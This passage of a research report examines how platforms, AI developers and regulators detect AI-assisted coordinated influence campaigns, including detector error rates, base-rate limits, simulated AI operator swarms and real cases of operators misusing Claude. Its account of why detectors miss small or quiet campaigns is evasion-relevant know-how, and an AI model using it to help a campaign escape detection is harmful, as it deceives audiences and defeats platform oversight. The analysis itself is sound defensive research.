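The detector worked less well on quieter campaigns. When each channel pushed a vague message once a day, the AUC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but on average at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. The real channels that most resembled one another ranked higher. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign to detect, the detector also had to flag about 17% of the real ones. At that threshold, it flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of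 those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones.

A different detector, based on similar wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the Iran–Israel war. The groups are small, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but the errors are clearly not spread evenly across them. News aggregators and state-aligned outlets repeat the same sources, so they look like campaigns.

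The test campaigns were simpler than a careful real campaign might be. Their channels were only two weeks old, and their operators never adapted. But detectors could also use signals that the test left out, such as shared infrastructure.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns among ordinary channels simulated by language models. In this simulation, even the detector that compared meaning was only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.6. The simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones, so the campaign no longer stood out. If more people let AI write their posts, real channels could also become more alike, making campaigns harder to detect.

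In the simulation, some ordinary channels restated the campaign's message after seeing it, and the detectors flagged many of them as members of the campaign. This problem is particularly relevant to network targeting because a successful seed spreads the same message and so looks like part of the campaign. Telling seeds from campaign accounts requires other evidence, such as the account's history and who posted the message first.

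In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, AI operators that knew who their teammates were reposted more of the same material and converged on the same story. According to Ballon, the researchers think platforms can detect such joint behaviour even when each post looks natural. The Telegram test supports this for campaigns that post often, but much less for those that post rarely.

People can also help detect bots. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social platform with 80 bots and 225 recruited participants, 86 of whom took an active part. The bots had learned through trial and error to spread a message while avoiding an automated detector. Combining participants' reports with the predictions of AI detectors worked better than either alone. But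 more than a quarter of the accounts were bots, and the participants knew to look for them, so reports from ordinary users would probably be less accurate.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

*Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) observes that coordinated accounts make up a very small share of the accounts in most historical cases, while most earlier researchers assumed a much larger share. That share greatly affects how useful a detector is.

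Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are coordinated. A detector catches 95% of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 950 coordinated accounts and 9,990 ordinary ones, so fewer than 9% of its flags are correct.

A second signal can help a lot if its errors differ from the first signal's. In the table, the second signal is as accurate as the first, and the platform flags only accounts that show both.

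| Evidence required | Coordinated accounts flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two signals with unrelated errors | 903 | 100 | 90% |
| Two signals, where half of the first signal's false alarms also show the second | 903 | 4,995 | 15% |

The case in the third row could easily happen. A very active news enthusiast will share the same links as many other people, and at the same times, so both signals fail at once.

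At the same error rates, a smaller share of a detector's flags are correct when coordinated accounts are rarer. Luceri and colleagues report that more than 95% of their trained model's flags were correct, and about one in 17 accounts in their data belonged to an operation. If the 95% figure applied to that mix, only about a quarter of the model's flags would be correct on a platform where one account in 1,000 is coordinated.

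*Agents in the Wild* (2026) shows how much the number of suspicious accounts depends on the standard of evidence. It checked 27,270 AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, for four signs that one operator controlled several of them: duplicate posts, activity at the same times, similar names and replies to their own posts. It found at least one sign in 3,734 agents (13.7%), but three or more in only 20. Nobody knows how many of the agents actually shared an operator, and an agent that replies to its own posts may have no connection to any other agent.

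### Why evidence about groups helps

Looking at groups can help even more than adding a signal. Suppose the 1,000 coordinated accounts form 50 groups of 20, and the platform can divide everyone else into 49,950 groups of 20. Suppose also that it investigates a group only if the detector flags at least five members. Nearly all of the 50 coordinated groups will qualify. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that even one ordinary group qualifies is about 7%.

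But ordinary groups can also trigger false alarms. If 1% of them contain people who behave alike for an innocent reason, such as supporting the same football team, the detector will flag about 500 ordinary groups along with the 50 coordinated ones, so again only about 9% of the flagged groups are coordinated. Looking at groups therefore helps when the detector can account for the ordinary reasons that people act alike.

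Silva and colleagues' results support the use of group evidence. When they judged each account by its single most suspicious partner and signal, the average AUC was 0.63. Adding up the evidence from all of an account's partners raised the average to 0.75. Combining different types of signal then added almost nothing.

A real platform also doesn't know the groups in advance, so it has to search for them, and there are so many possible groups that some will look suspicious by chance. Iannucci and colleagues tested this on 26 known operations, using seven types of behaviour such as reposting and sharing links. Their methods found an unusually close-knit group in almost every network, even when it wasn't the operation. When they combined all seven types of behaviour, between 78% and 96% of the accounts in a typical flagged group were ordinary ones. A close-knit group is therefore weak evidence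 of an operation by itself.

A detector can find a group of accounts only if its members are similar enough. To measure this, it can score each pair of accounts by −ln(*p*) − 1, where *p* is the pair's p-value, so unrelated pairs average 0. Among *n* accounts, one practical test finds a group of *k* when the average score across pairs of its members is above √*n*/(*k* − 1).

To find a group of 100 among 10,000 accounts, a detector needs an average score of about 1, and to find a group of 20 it needs about 5.3. These scores correspond to typical p-values of about 0.13 for pairs in the larger group and 0.002 for pairs in the smaller one. Below a score of about 0.8, no method could reliably detect the group of 20, even with unlimited computing power. These limits assume that the pairs' p-values are independent, which is rarely quite true, but they explain why a detector that easily finds a large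 campaign can miss a small one.

In theory, four equally strong and independent signals would halve the required score. The real gain was smaller because pairs of accounts usually shared only one or two types of behaviour, and different members of an operation did different things.

### Who can see each step

No single organisation can see a whole campaign. The table takes the five steps of network targeting in order.

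| Step | Who is best placed to notice | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the network | Platforms, if someone collects many profiles; AI developers, if a model sorts them | Data that the operator bought or already had |
| Choosing seeds | AI developers, if the operator asks a model for help | Choices the operator makes with ordinary software |
| Winning seeds over | Platforms, which see who contacts whom; the people approached | Phone calls, meetings and contact through other services |
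| Passing the message on | Platforms, for public posts; newsrooms and public offices that receive it | Private conversations |
| Lasting effect | Researchers who survey the audience | What people would have thought without the campaign |

AI developers can see intentions that never appear in a post. Iranian operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, then repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. A platform that saw only their finished posts would not have had this information.

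An AI company can't see the plan if the operator runs a model on their own computer. It can also see only fragments if the operator spreads the work over many accounts, as one in Bangladesh did with 29 Claude accounts. But the operator still has to contact people somewhere, so a platform may be able to see a pattern of approaches even when no AI company can see the plan. On services with end-to-end encryption, the company running the service can't read the messages but may still know who contacted whom.

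### How investigators found the 2026 cases

Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September report through tips. The project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic and helped confirm who was behind it. OpenAI passed on information about the Kenyan operator, who had apparently returned to OpenAI's service after an earlier ban. Anthropic attributes the other seven discoveries to its own detection systems or investigations.

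OpenAI also shared information with Meta, which reviewed it and then disrupted Facebook and Instagram activity linked to the International Burke Institute, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article. The article argues that AI companies should publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies already do, so that journalists, researchers and other companies can follow the leads.

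These cases are good evidence that sharing information helps, but they don't show which detection method works best, because Anthropic rarely explains what first drew its attention to an account. Detection also wasn't always fast. The report covers disruptions from December 2025 onward, so LKM's network kept its access to Claude for at least 11 weeks after its sites published the nearly identical articles.

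Anthropic mentions no case that began with a complaint from someone the operators had approached. Apparently none of the impersonated Iranian activist's contacts alerted the company. They probably had no reason to suspect that an AI model was involved, and wouldn't have known which company to tell.

### Private approaches to advisers and editors

An operator might send one message to each of twenty advisers from accounts with no history of posting together. Monitors would have no shared hashtags to compare, and twenty messages would not stand out on a large platform. The advisers and their offices would be the most likely to notice the campaign.

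Offices can check identities. An editor who calls a supposed author's university, using a number from the university's own website, will catch many invented people. But the check shows only that a person exists. The local employees of the Russian front organisation in Latin America were real, and so were the two people for whom an operator wrote UN testimony. Checking everyone who writes in would also make it harder for ordinary constituents and anonymous sources to be heard, so it makes more sense to check only people who offer research, articles or testimony.

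In contact reporting, staff tell a central security team about unusual approaches. The team can learn little from one odd message but may see a pattern in two similar ones. If each of the twenty advisers has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that the team receives at least two reports is 26%. At a 20% reporting rate, it is 93%. This works only if the reports go to the same place, since advisers in different offices could each tell their own manager without anyone seeing the connection.

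Reporting also has a base-rate problem, because advisers receive many unexpected but honest messages. If staff had to report every foreign academic who wrote to them, the team would get more reports than it could handle, and some advisers might stop replying to foreigners. A narrower rule could cover only people who hide who they work for, offer money, or ask an adviser to pass something on without naming the source.

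The third defence is to make people disclose whom they represent. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work for a foreign government or other foreign client to register, with some exceptions, and to label the material they distribute. Britain began a similar scheme in July 2025. Members of the European Parliament must publish their meetings with lobbyists and representatives of foreign governments.

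A covert operator won't register voluntarily, and a deceived intermediary can't disclose a client she doesn't know about. Registration and disclosure rules are more useful with commercial firms, which have something to lose and can ask their clients who is paying. Published meeting records also let a journalist notice that several legislators have met the same unfamiliar institute.

### Proposals and rules

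Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory to bring together evidence that is now scattered. This network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international institutions would agree on common standards of evidence, give approved researchers a secure place to analyse data and publish verified reports. An impartial international body would investigate the most serious cross-border cases. Regulators could use the reports to decide on penalties.

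The observatory would address the main weakness in the table above, that each organisation sees only part of a campaign. But it would need data from companies and support from governments, some of which run influence operations. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge these political obstacles. They want platforms to monitor continuously for coordination, with public audits, and doubt that voluntary measures would be enough. Luca Luceri, who worked on both the 2023 detection study and Orlando and colleagues' simulation, told Ballon that aggressive bot removal could reduce a platform's active user count, which gives it a reason to hold back.

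They also suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms. The Telegram results suggest that a detector that fails in a simulation might still work on a real platform, because real people write more varied posts than the simulated users did. Adding invented campaigns to real data seems more informative, at least until simulated users become as varied as real ones.

Iannucci and colleagues had only a sample of ordinary accounts, so many links and posts in their data had just two users. In those cases, they couldn't tell whether the two accounts had coordinated or had separately responded to a popular post. Complete data from a platform would help by showing how everyone else responded.

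The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a national regulator request non-public data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study risks such as harm to elections. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access to public data that the same law requires. The law was written for platforms and search engines, so it gives researchers no general right to see how operators use an AI model to plan a campaign.

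The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with the models themselves. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for several serious risks. One is harmful manipulation, which includes helping someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This definition fits both uses of network targeting well.

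Developers' safety frameworks have treated the risk differently from one another. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and said it would handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a capability threshold meant to trigger further safety measures.

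A company can set a threshold that prompts it to act before releasing a model, and it can investigate how people use the model on its own service. But a threshold for network targeting is hard to set because no established test measures how far the model's influence would spread through a listener's friends.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

Monitoring for network targeting would require a company to analyse who talks to whom and what they believe, which is also what a surveillance agency wants to know. Anthropic banned an account that used Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform for tracking Iranian and Gulf social media users. The platform recorded where people lived and sorted them by demographic group and by whether they supported the government. A government could similarly misuse a system for finding coordinated accounts to find protesters, since they also share links, repeat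 slogans and post at the same time.

AI developers face a similar conflict. Anthropic exposed the Iranian operators by examining what they had told Claude, but many people confide in chatbots about their health, work and politics. Automated screening that passes only a few conversations to human investigators reduces the intrusion. But when misuse is rare, most of those conversations could still belong to innocent people, as most flagged accounts did in the example above.

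False accusations do harm even if a platform doesn't ban anyone. Schroeder and colleagues suggest optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. If the errors were as uneven as they were on Telegram, the labels would discredit some political communities much more than others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend checking such detectors' error rates for each community. Schroeder and colleagues would require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordination, while allowing for false positives. The account's owner would also need a way to appeal.

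Requiring users to prove that they are human would make large numbers of fake accounts more expensive. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online lack identity documents, that biometric checks create privacy risks and that hackers can take over verified accounts. Real-name rules would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The Iranian activist's contacts were victims of impersonation, but a public record of their identities could have put them in far greater danger.

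Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously, with cryptography protecting their identities. This could limit how many accounts one person controls. It would do little to stop an operator who pays real people to lend their accounts, or one who needs only a single convincing account to write to an adviser.
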